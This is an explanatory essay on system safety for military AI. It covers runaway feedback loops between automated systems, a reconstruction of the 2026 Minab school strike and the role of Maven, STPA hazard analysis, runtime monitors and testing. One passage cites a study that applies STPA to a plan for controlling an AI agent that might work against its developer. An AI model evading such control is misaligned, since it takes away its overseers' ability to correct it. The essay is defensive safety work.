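In war, a system may form a feedback loop with an enemy system that its integrator has never seen. A similar loop formed between two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly development, had reached $23.7 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at 1.2706 times the first one's. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round.

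The same arithmetic applies to two armed forces. Suppose one side's system answers each hostile act with a times the force it detects, and the other side's system answers with b times. Each full exchange then multiplies the level of force by a × b. An incident dies out if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For example, the invented base's side might choose a cautious system with a = 0.8, which always answers with less force than it detects, while the opponent's system has b = 1.5. The product is 1.2, so the force grows 38-fold after 20 exchanges. At ten seconds per exchange, this takes just over three minutes.

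The base's integrator could test that cautious system for years without finding the problem, because the danger also depends on b. The opponent has good reason to keep b secret and may change it at short notice with a software update. A misreading can start an exchange that neither side ordered, for example if the base launches interceptors at a stray surveillance drone and the opponent's system labels the interceptors as attack drones.

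The best-documented case of automated systems reacting to each other at high speed is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in the US stock market. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. It describes how, on a day when traders were already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

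High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster. Other firms' systems paused when prices moved too sharply, which left fewer buyers. At its lowest, the main share index was about 9% below the previous day's close. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

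The exchange disputed the regulators' account, arguing that the firm's order was too small a part of the day's trading to have had such an effect. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Whatever started the fall, under the seller's rule high volume counted as a sign that the market could absorb more, even though the volume came largely from programs trading with each other.

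The analogy with war holds for the mechanism. Each program followed a rule that made sense on its own, the owners could not see one another's rules, and the programs reacted to each other faster than people could discuss what was happening. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, calls a military version a "flash war". There is no public record of one having happened.

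The comparison with markets is weaker when it comes to remedies. All the traders used exchanges that could halt trading for everyone at once, and the authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Opposing armies have no shared system that can halt both sides, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Traders also wanted to make money and would have preferred to avoid the crash, while an enemy may want escalation. On the other hand, wars usually move more slowly than markets. Missiles and drones take minutes or hours to arrive and are in limited supply, and most governments still require a person to approve a large attack.

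An armed force can install part of a circuit breaker on its own. For example, it could let the base's system fire automatically at up to five objects in ten minutes and require an officer's approval for any more. That would cap the base's contribution to an exchange, whatever the value of b. But an opponent who learned the limit could send six drones, so the officer would have to be ready to decide about the sixth within seconds.

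## The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US targeting records still classified it as a military site. The error passed through an AI-enabled planning system and several human reviews without being corrected before the strike.

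Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156 in April, including 120 students, 26 teachers and an unborn child. The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. Staff had just begun sending the children home because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect them before the strike.

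### Where the evidence comes from

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. According to the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Reuters had reported by 5 March that an initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Weapons analysts identified a Tomahawk from fragments at the site, and the US is the only country in the war that uses them, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump at first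 blamed Iran, and in September the US had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

The causes are less certain. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and on more than two dozen other people, all unnamed. The officials said they could not share everything they knew. Many other articles repeat their claims about AI but rely on the same interviews, so they don't confirm the claims.

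### How the error reached the missiles

The classification was probably correct when somebody first entered it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that satellite images show a wall going up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to US Central Command.

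The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB, the database at the centre of this work, as a 1980s system that relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The database evidently worked as designed, storing and returning what people had entered. The failure occurred because planners took a label that described the site at the last update as a description of the site in 2026. The DIA had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, which may be why nobody corrected the record.

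One analyst did notice changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. The analyst and the tool both worked as they should have, and the failure was the missing link. Published accounts describe the note as being about modifications, so it may not have identified the building as a school. Even so, a note about new walls would have given a later reviewer a reason to look again.

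Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a report that the military used seven-year-old images. That would date them to about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there. Perhaps the images were not sharp enough, or nobody examined them to find out what the building was for.

Several organisations were responsible for catching such an error. When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers should update them with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and officers at Central Command should check the data they receive. According to The New York Times, investigators did not yet know in March why nobody had double-checked the record. If each organisation assumed that another had checked it, this was a failure of responsibility at the interface between them.

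The site then went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. That was reasonable given the record, since the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Nothing published suggests that Maven misread the record or calculated the wrong position. But the officials told Bloomberg that some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It's unclear why they expected this, but it resembles automation bias. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003, though their alarm software had once worked, whereas Maven may never have had the function these personnel relied on.

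They also had little time. The New Indian Express (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's account, says that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

People still reviewed the site. The usual review sequence includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the classification reportedly stayed high throughout. Each reviewer may have done the assigned task properly. A lawyer asked whether the US may attack a Revolutionary Guard naval facility can correctly answer yes, even though the site is now a school. The reviews all relied on the premise that the site was still a naval facility, so this was a common-cause failure. Semafor's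 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones.

Two checks could have started from different information. Commanders can request *target vetting*, an optional review of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command requested it for Minab, although a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, but he also described targeting as a neglected career and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. Israel might have provided the second check, but two Israeli officials told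 The Washington Post (2026) that the US had not discussed this target with Israeli forces beforehand.

The other possible check was a civilian-harm team, whose work includes mapping the civilians around a target and looking for less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon had built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021. Hegseth then cut them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of its members reviewed Minab before the strike. The officials attributed this to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's review had become routine but was not mandatory.

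It is unclear whether the team would have caught the mistake. But its members would have begun by asking who lived, worked or studied near the target, while most other reviewers apparently began with the record. Of the missing safeguards, the team was therefore the most likely to have caught the mistake, provided that the one remaining person had time to look at more than a few of the 1,000 sites.

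The missiles worked too. They hit the building at the coordinates that officers had chosen for them.

### Was AI to blame?

Early reports mostly said that AI had not caused the strike. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause and described the strike as a common human error in wartime. A good precedent for this view dates from 1999, long before Maven existed. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread too thin.

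This reading is right only if the same officers, with the same record, would have hit the school without Maven. They might have, because the Guard's navy was so important to the plan that the site could easily have been on a much shorter list. But it is less certain that officers with fewer targets and no software to rely on would have approved the site without checking it again.

The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg gave AI a larger role, and said that some personnel at Central Command had relied on it too much. For that to be true, a mistaken belief about the software must have led at least one person to skip or shorten a check that could have revealed the school. The officials' published remarks, if accurate, establish that the belief existed but don't identify the check.

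Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software at Minab. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, and said that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand these tools in ways that differ from the contract.

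The company's statement may therefore be correct about the contract, but it does not settle whether the design was safe. Clearing the software as well would require knowing that Maven showed how old the record was, and that nothing in its display or training materials suggested it would find errors. Palantir had employees at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They may have had a chance to learn what officers expected of the software, but nobody has reported whether they did.

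A formula helps to separate these explanations. The expected number of strikes on wrongly classified sites is

N · r · m,

where N is the number of targets, r is the share whose records are wrong, and m is the share of those errors that the reviews miss. The early reports were mainly about r, the stale records. The claim of over-reliance is about m. Faster software can increase N, and it can also increase m if commanders use the time they save to approve more targets instead of checking each one longer.

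Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5% of records are wrong. A slower campaign has 200 targets, and its reviews miss 20% of the errors, so the expected number of mistaken strikes is 200 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.2. A faster campaign has 1,000 targets, and its reviews miss 60% of the errors, so the expected number is 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.6 = 3. That is 15 times as high, even though the records are no worse and the software has added no errors. On the present evidence, it seems most likely that the old record caused the error at Minab and that speed and misplaced trust in Maven made people less likely to find it.

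The role of language models is even less clear. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, according to News Times (2026). He added that a use of this kind would not have violated the company's "red lines".

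In *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, the Iranian news agency ABNA24 quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as seeing "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting in the war at all, although she wanted that confirmed. Applied to the whole war, her statement conflicts with what senior US officials told Klare and others about Maven's role in choosing targets.

The Los Angeles Times reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target, and that this was worse than negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Hindustan Times notes that the mission's report is not binding but could eventually support a case in an international court. A White House spokeswoman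 dismissed the report and said that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

### Would a more accurate model have helped?

A better model would probably not have prevented the strike if it had the same job and the same inputs. A better vision model would have found the building and placed it more precisely on the map. A better language model would have summarised the record more faithfully, including its mistake, and a better ranking program would still have put a building recorded as an important naval facility near the top. If the record is the only evidence of what a building is for, no improvement in the model can reveal that the record is wrong.

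It might have helped to have a model compare each record with recent imagery and public maps and send any conflict to an analyst. Suppose such a model checks the 1,000 targets in the invented faster campaign, five of which have wrong records, and flags four of those five and about 50 (5%) of the correct ones. At half an hour per flag, analysts would need 27 hours to examine all 54, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. If the model's misses were independent of the reviewers' misses, and analysts resolved every flag correctly, the expected number of mistaken strikes would fall from 3 to 0.6.

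Current general-purpose models may not be good enough to distinguish the school from a military target. The evaluation company Vals gave several of them satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the base, and asked them to identify military targets. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model tested. Anthropic acknowledged the results were unacceptable. Recent photographs alone would therefore not have guaranteed a correct answer, even from a model newer than any available in February.

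The test was simplified, though, and does not show that any of these models contributed to the strike. Vals counted the school as marked if a model's box covered it, so a box drawn loosely around the neighbouring base could count too. The models also had to find targets, sometimes exactly three. An integrator who wanted a model to act as a check would have to test it on a different question, such as whether anything in the picture contradicts the record.

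### What has changed since

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. One unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. No published figure shows how many errors they miss.

These functions add a safeguard only if they use information independent of the original record. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would meet that condition. If the new functions only compare military databases with each other, they will miss any error those databases share. The new functions also make the officers' old expectation partly true, which could lead officers to check less carefully.

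There is less evidence of changes outside Maven. Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has told Congress that the command is working to reduce such harm. But no source reports that the Pentagon has rebuilt the civilian-harm team or connected the analyst's tool to the target database. When Bloomberg asked about the database problems, the DIA did not directly address them. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the Pentagon to release its report, and the House version would require the Pentagon to send it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion.

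The investigation has also moved slowly. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Some early accounts also remain unexplained. One person told The Washington Post in March that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the US had mistaken the school for it. Later accounts say the school site itself was wrongly classified, but without the full report outsiders can't rule out that both mistakes contributed.

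The public also does not know whether the DIA had newer information elsewhere, who last approved the record, or what Maven displayed beside it. If Maven showed the date of the last update, the reviewers overlooked a reason to doubt the target. If it showed only the label, they would have had to search another system to learn how old the information was.

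## Setting safety requirements from the whole system down

Someone who wanted to prevent another strike like the one at Minab could start from the loss, the deaths of children in a school, and work out which states of the whole system could lead to it. That produces requirements for every part, such as a limit on how old a target record may be before somebody has to look at the building again. They would learn little from a list of what Maven's models can do, but developers usually start by measuring a model's capabilities. The integrator then looks for a use for which the score seems good enough.

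The best-known method for working downwards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's theory that accidents are failures of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out its four steps. An analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of controllers, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and works out how each could come about.

### The four steps at the invented base

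At the base with the counter-drone system, the losses might be deaths on the base, deaths in friendly or civilian aircraft, and damage that stops the base from operating. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside it are unfavourable. Dobbe notes that this definition directs attention to states the system should never be in, which gives designers more freedom to remove them. An enemy drone ten kilometres away is not a hazard in this sense, because the base can't decide where the enemy flies. The base does have some control over these three states:

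- Hazard 1: an interceptor is flying at or close to an aircraft that is not hostile.
- Hazard 2: a hostile drone is near the base and nobody has sent an interceptor.
- Hazard 3: an interceptor is about to hit a drone above people or fuel.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information each of them has.

| Controller | Orders | Information |
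|---|---|---|
| Base commander | Allow or forbid automatic firing | Intelligence warnings, the operator's reports |
| Operator | Fire, hold or abort | The display, alarms, anything within sight or hearing |
| Air traffic staff | Clear a helicopter to land or send it away | Flight plans, radio calls |
| Interceptor's guidance | Steer | The track's position, its own seeker |

The classifier is not in the first column because it gives no orders and only supplies part of the operator's information. If the commander lets interceptors launch on the alarm alone, the classifier becomes a controller, and each false alarm becomes an order to fire. The table also shows a gap: the air traffic staff get no warning that the operator is about to shoot.

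Next, the analyst takes each order and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Kind of unsafe order | Invented example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it is unsafe | The operator fires while a medical helicopter is near the interceptor's path | 1 |
| Not given | The operator does not fire at an approaching attack drone | 2 |
| Given too early or too late | The operator fires when the drone is already above the fuel store | 3 |
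| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The commander leaves automatic firing on after a raid | 1 |

The last kind applies to orders that stay in force, not to an order to fire, which takes only a moment. The example is more dangerous than it looks because helicopters come for the wounded just after a raid. If six arrive and the classifier has an independent 2% chance of flagging each, there is an 11% chance that the base fires at one or more.

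### A correct label that hides a helicopter

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for *causal scenarios*, which are ways a sensible controller could give an unsafe order. For the first row of the table, the analyst must explain why an operator who would never knowingly endanger a helicopter might fire when one is nearby. The most likely reason is that the operator doesn't know it is there. So the analyst examines every way information about a helicopter reaches the operator, and how each could fail.

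Suppose the display gets crowded during raids, so the integrator sets it to hide every track labelled "not hostile". A medical helicopter approaches, the classifier labels it correctly, and the display hides it. The operator sees an attack drone, also correctly labelled, and fires. The interceptor climbs through the helicopter's approach path, and its seeker locks on to the helicopter because it is larger than the drone.

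No test of the classifier could reveal this hazard, because both labels are correct. A more accurate classifier would make the hazard slightly worse by hiding helicopters more reliably.

Several requirements follow from this scenario and from the one with the automatic firing:

1. The display shows every crewed aircraft, whatever its label.
2. The launch software refuses an order if the interceptor's path would come within 300 metres of a crewed aircraft.
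3. The air traffic staff get a warning before each launch, and the operator can abort an interceptor in flight.
4. Automatic firing ends after ten minutes unless the commander renews it.

The first two of these create a new task for the classifier, although none is about its accuracy. The label "not hostile" covers birds as well as helicopters, and if the launch software blocked every shot near a bird, it would block many necessary ones. The classifier therefore needs a separate label for crewed aircraft. A developer who started from the original two-label model would have had no reason to add a third label.

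### From a tolerable loss to an error rate

An integrator can also work down from a loss to a number. Let T be the highest tolerable rate of mistaken shots at crewed aircraft per year, F the number of their flights near the base per year, and s the probability that every other safeguard fails after a false alarm. The classifier may then wrongly flag a crewed aircraft with a probability of at most

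c = T / (F · s).

Suppose the armed forces will tolerate one such shot in 1,000 years, and the base has 1,000 flights a year. The operator misses one false alarm in 20, and the launch software misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, s is 0.0005 and c is 0.2%. But if the operator and the software rely on the same flight schedule, the operator may miss every helicopter that the software misses. In that case s is 0.01, and c falls to 0.01%.

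The developer's false-alarm rate of 2% can't be compared with either limit, because it is an average over birds, hobbyists' drones and aircraft. The developer can at least use the formula to identify which rate to measure. The formula also shows that giving the operator a separate source of information could relax the requirement twentyfold, which may be cheaper than improving the model. The developer should not choose T.

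### How STPA compares with older methods

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), an engineer lists how each part can fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. The list for the base's classifier would include wrong and missing labels but not correct ones, so the analysis would probably miss the hidden helicopter.

A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event, such as an interceptor hitting a helicopter, and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. It could include the hidden helicopter only if the analyst thought to add an event in which nothing had failed. Engineers also use fault trees to calculate probabilities, but this is difficult for software. By convention, they set the probability of a software error to 1 unless an analysis justifies a lower figure.

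Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that analysing a system's parts separately works when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops. They describe a US Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile, even though no part had failed.

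The handbook also claims that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. But Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates, and as evidence they cite presentations at workshops held by their own university. In an independent comparison, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

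Another weakness of STPA is that it produces many cases to consider and does not rank them. Five controllers with four orders each, and four ways for each order to be unsafe, give 80 combinations before the analyst has considered weather or workload. The results also depend on the control structure the analyst draws. An analyst who leaves out the air traffic staff will not discover that they need a warning. In the last step, the analyst has to work out what a controller could wrongly treat as true. AI makes this harder, because engineers can find the answer in the code of an ordinary program but not reliably in a neural network's parameters.

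Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI anyway. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published plan for controlling an AI agent that might work against its own developer. The analysis identified causes of hazards that a less structured one might miss. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a second look at any plan tends to find something new. Showing that STPA prevents accidents would require comparing many similar systems over years, which would be hard because accidents are rare.

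The methods work best together for the base. FMEA suits the radar's power supply, which mostly causes trouble by breaking, while STPA suits the display, the operator and the classifier, which can cause trouble even when nothing has broken.

### How the US standard grades software

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how much control it has and how severe a mishap could be, rather than relying on estimates of how often it will fail. It does so because engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software in the same way as that of hardware, according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls grading by control a unique feature of the standard.

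The table shows the grades for catastrophic mishaps, the standard's worst category, which includes deaths. A lower *criticality index* means the developer has to do more checking.

| Software control category | Degree of control | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, and nothing can step in to prevent the mishap | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or gives information that needs immediate action | 1 |
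| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | None | 5 |

The requirements at the top of this table are poorly suited to learned models. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, explain that an index of 1 requires analysis of the code itself, including tests of whether each condition in the program affects its decisions. They conclude that developers probably could not complete these tasks for a learned model. A neural network's code mostly repeats the same few arithmetic operations, so one test image can run nearly every line yet reveal almost nothing about how the model will handle the next image.

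The two Navy engineers and their co-author recommend giving the model less control, so that it falls into category 3. The advice is sensible, but an integrator could appear to follow it just by adding an operator. Category 3 requires independent, redundant safeguards, and at the invented base the operator's binoculars provide an independent check only by day. The model could therefore have more control over the weapon in practice after sunset, even with the same operator, so the integrator should grade it by its worst case.

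For hardware, the standard rates a risk by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. In a 2024 paper from a safety consultancy, *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf argue that this does not work for AI, partly because the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine. They add that even a slight change in operating conditions can significantly alter a model's success rate. The paper promotes the consultancy's own process. Its objection is weaker where a developer has measured the model's success rate separately for each condition.

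### What an aircraft needs from its camera

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which guides an aircraft along a taxiway, provides a clear example of deriving a model's requirements from the system around it. A neural network uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

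In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues used the assume-guarantee rule to work out what the network has to guarantee. In the simplest version, they divided both the distance and the angle into three ranges (left, middle and right), which gives nine possible outputs. They first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe if the network is always correct. Then they allowed the network to output anything, and a program worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the outputs that lead to them.

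Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing right. Going straight ahead would take it off the taxiway, and turning further right would exceed the permitted angle, so the controller has to turn left. Three of the nine outputs make it do so: the correct one, and two wrong but harmless ones that place the aircraft either in the middle and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight ahead. When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight ahead, any output is safe for one step.

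This requirement is weaker than perfect accuracy, and a developer can test it on single images. The paper gives the network's error rates for distance and angle, and its model treats the two as independent. On those figures, the network's output in the right-hand position is exactly correct only 31% of the time but safe 74% of the time. The network is therefore safer than its accuracy suggests, but it would still cause a violation in that position about one time in four.

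Păsăreanu and colleagues also turned the requirement into a runtime monitor, which reads the network's outputs and stops the aircraft before it acts on an unsafe one. The monitor has only seven states, one for each position the aircraft can safely reach in the simplified model. It needs no other sensor because the starting position and the commands so far determine where the aircraft is. On a real taxiway, a slippery patch could put the aircraft somewhere else, so the guarantee depends on how well the model describes the aircraft's movement.

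To guarantee safety, the monitor sometimes has to stop the aircraft. In a long enough run, it is almost certain to do so at least once, though this takes longer with a more accurate network. Stopping on a taxiway is usually just a nuisance. In this design, the monitor keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, and the network's accuracy determines how often the aircraft completes its journey.

Where a guarantee is impossible, engineers can calculate the probability of failure. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) did this using the network's results on 11,108 images. With distance divided into five ranges, the network was right about distance 62% of the time and about angle 70% of the time. The researchers then added a check that rejected images the network was likely to get wrong. It accepted 82% of the images, and accuracy on those was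 66% for distance and 76% for angle. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway also fell. But the calculation assumes that the images in use will resemble the original 11,108.

That assumption matters a great deal here. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet judged the angle correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They therefore model bright and dark stretches separately and join the results:

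P(failure) = P(failure in stretch 1) + Σ P(reaching the end of stretch 1 in position i) · P(failure in stretch 2 from position i).

They also derive a limit on the risk that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches, which is useful because nobody can control the cloud cover. The integrator still has to list the conditions in advance and collect images for each one.

### Monitors that can take over

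TaxiNet's monitor can only stop the aircraft. A more capable design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them.

Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor allows a command from the complex controller only if every state it could lead to in the next step is in R. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R. The proof uses the same step-by-step reasoning that works for parts that depend on each other, and it holds whatever neural network serves as the complex controller.

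The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. Suppose an interceptor from the invented base must never cross the runway, and the simple controller only brakes it to a hover. An interceptor travelling at 50 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres to stop. A reaction time of half a second adds 25 metres, and a possible position error adds 15, so the monitor must trigger the braking at least 165 metres from the runway. If the position data arrive two seconds late, the margin grows by another 100 metres. A wide margin also prevents some legitimate interceptions, so better position data would make the defence more effective as well as safer.

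The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014. Here the pilot is the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes over, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, including a student who lost consciousness during a training flight in 2016.

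Its designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not getting in the pilot's way, and third to preventing collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots often fly low on purpose and would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made it wait until almost the last moment when it could still save the aircraft. It doesn't need to identify why the aircraft is diving, because an unconscious pilot, a distracted pilot and a faulty autopilot all produce the same dangerous path.

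The system does need a map of the ground. That map can contain errors, just as a target database can, but mountains change much more slowly than the use of a building.

### Why no monitor can recognise a school

A program can calculate whether a path crosses the edge of a runway because surveyors can measure that edge, but nobody can write a comparable formula for whether a building is a school. That depends on how people use the building, which its shape and position may not show. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that it isn't even clear how to specify formally that an image contains a car.

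An integrator could train a second model to recognise schools and let it block strikes. This might be worth doing, but the second model would have its own error rate and could miss the same schools as the first, so it would not give the kind of guarantee that the F-16's system gives. Likewise, the National Academies note that a system that relies on machine learning to judge whether it is within its intended conditions will sometimes judge wrongly.

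Kroll and Berzins describe making strong claims about learned models by setting bounds within which any behaviour is safe, but they warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. For a runway, the main assumption is that the position data are accurate, which engineers can test. For a list of protected buildings, the main assumption is that the list contains every school. A monitor can reliably block strikes on listed coordinates, but it will allow a strike on a school missing from the list.

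STPA can still help, because it directs attention to the conditions under which people approve a target. The unsafe order is a strike on a building whose use has changed since somebody last checked. A program cannot calculate whether the use has changed, but it can determine when the last check took place. The software could offer a target for approval only if an analyst had examined a recent image of it, or only if the record agreed with a public map. Either rule could have delayed the strike at Minab long enough for someone to notice the wall between the school and the base.

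Following such rules takes time. If 300 of 1,000 targets in a hypothetical campaign have old records, and each new check takes half an hour, analysts need 150 hours. A commander in a hurry could shorten the checks, and an analyst could renew a date after a quick glance at the picture. The record would then be up to date, but the software could not detect how carefully it had been checked.

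## Testing the combined system and arguing that it is safe

Testers have to watch real analysts work under time pressure to find out whether they examine a target or just renew the date on its record. Testing the model or the software that enforces the rule can't show this. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offers separate frameworks for four levels of test: models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational use. The table applies them to the invented base.

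| Level | What testers would do | What they can find | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the classifier on stored tracks | Error rates for each kind of object, light and weather | Anything that depends on the display, the operator or the enemy |
| Systems integration | Connect the classifier to the real cameras, tracker and display, then delay or corrupt messages | Wrong formats, old labels, missing connections | How people read the screen and what they do next |
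| Human-systems integration | Stage raids for operators, with known model mistakes mixed in | How often operators accept wrong labels or overrule right ones | The effects of fear, long shifts and pressure from commanders |
| Operational use | Have an ordinary crew defend the base against a team trying to get drones through | Failures that involve staffing, radio calls, procedures and tactics | Rare failures, and tactics the opposing team did not think of |

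If a drone reaches the fuel store in an operational trial and the reason is unclear, results from the other levels can help testers find the cause. But CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Testers at the base should therefore count the drones that get through and the harmless objects the crew fires at, as well as the correct labels.

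Small changes in the setting can also change which design is best. In *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, Singh (2025) simulated mine-clearing with several ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Making the map larger, with the same density of bombs, greatly changed how some of these arrangements performed relative to the others. A tester who used only the small map could have recommended the wrong arrangement, and few testers would have thought to try a larger one because the change looked harmless. A simulation can't show how large the effect would be with real mines.

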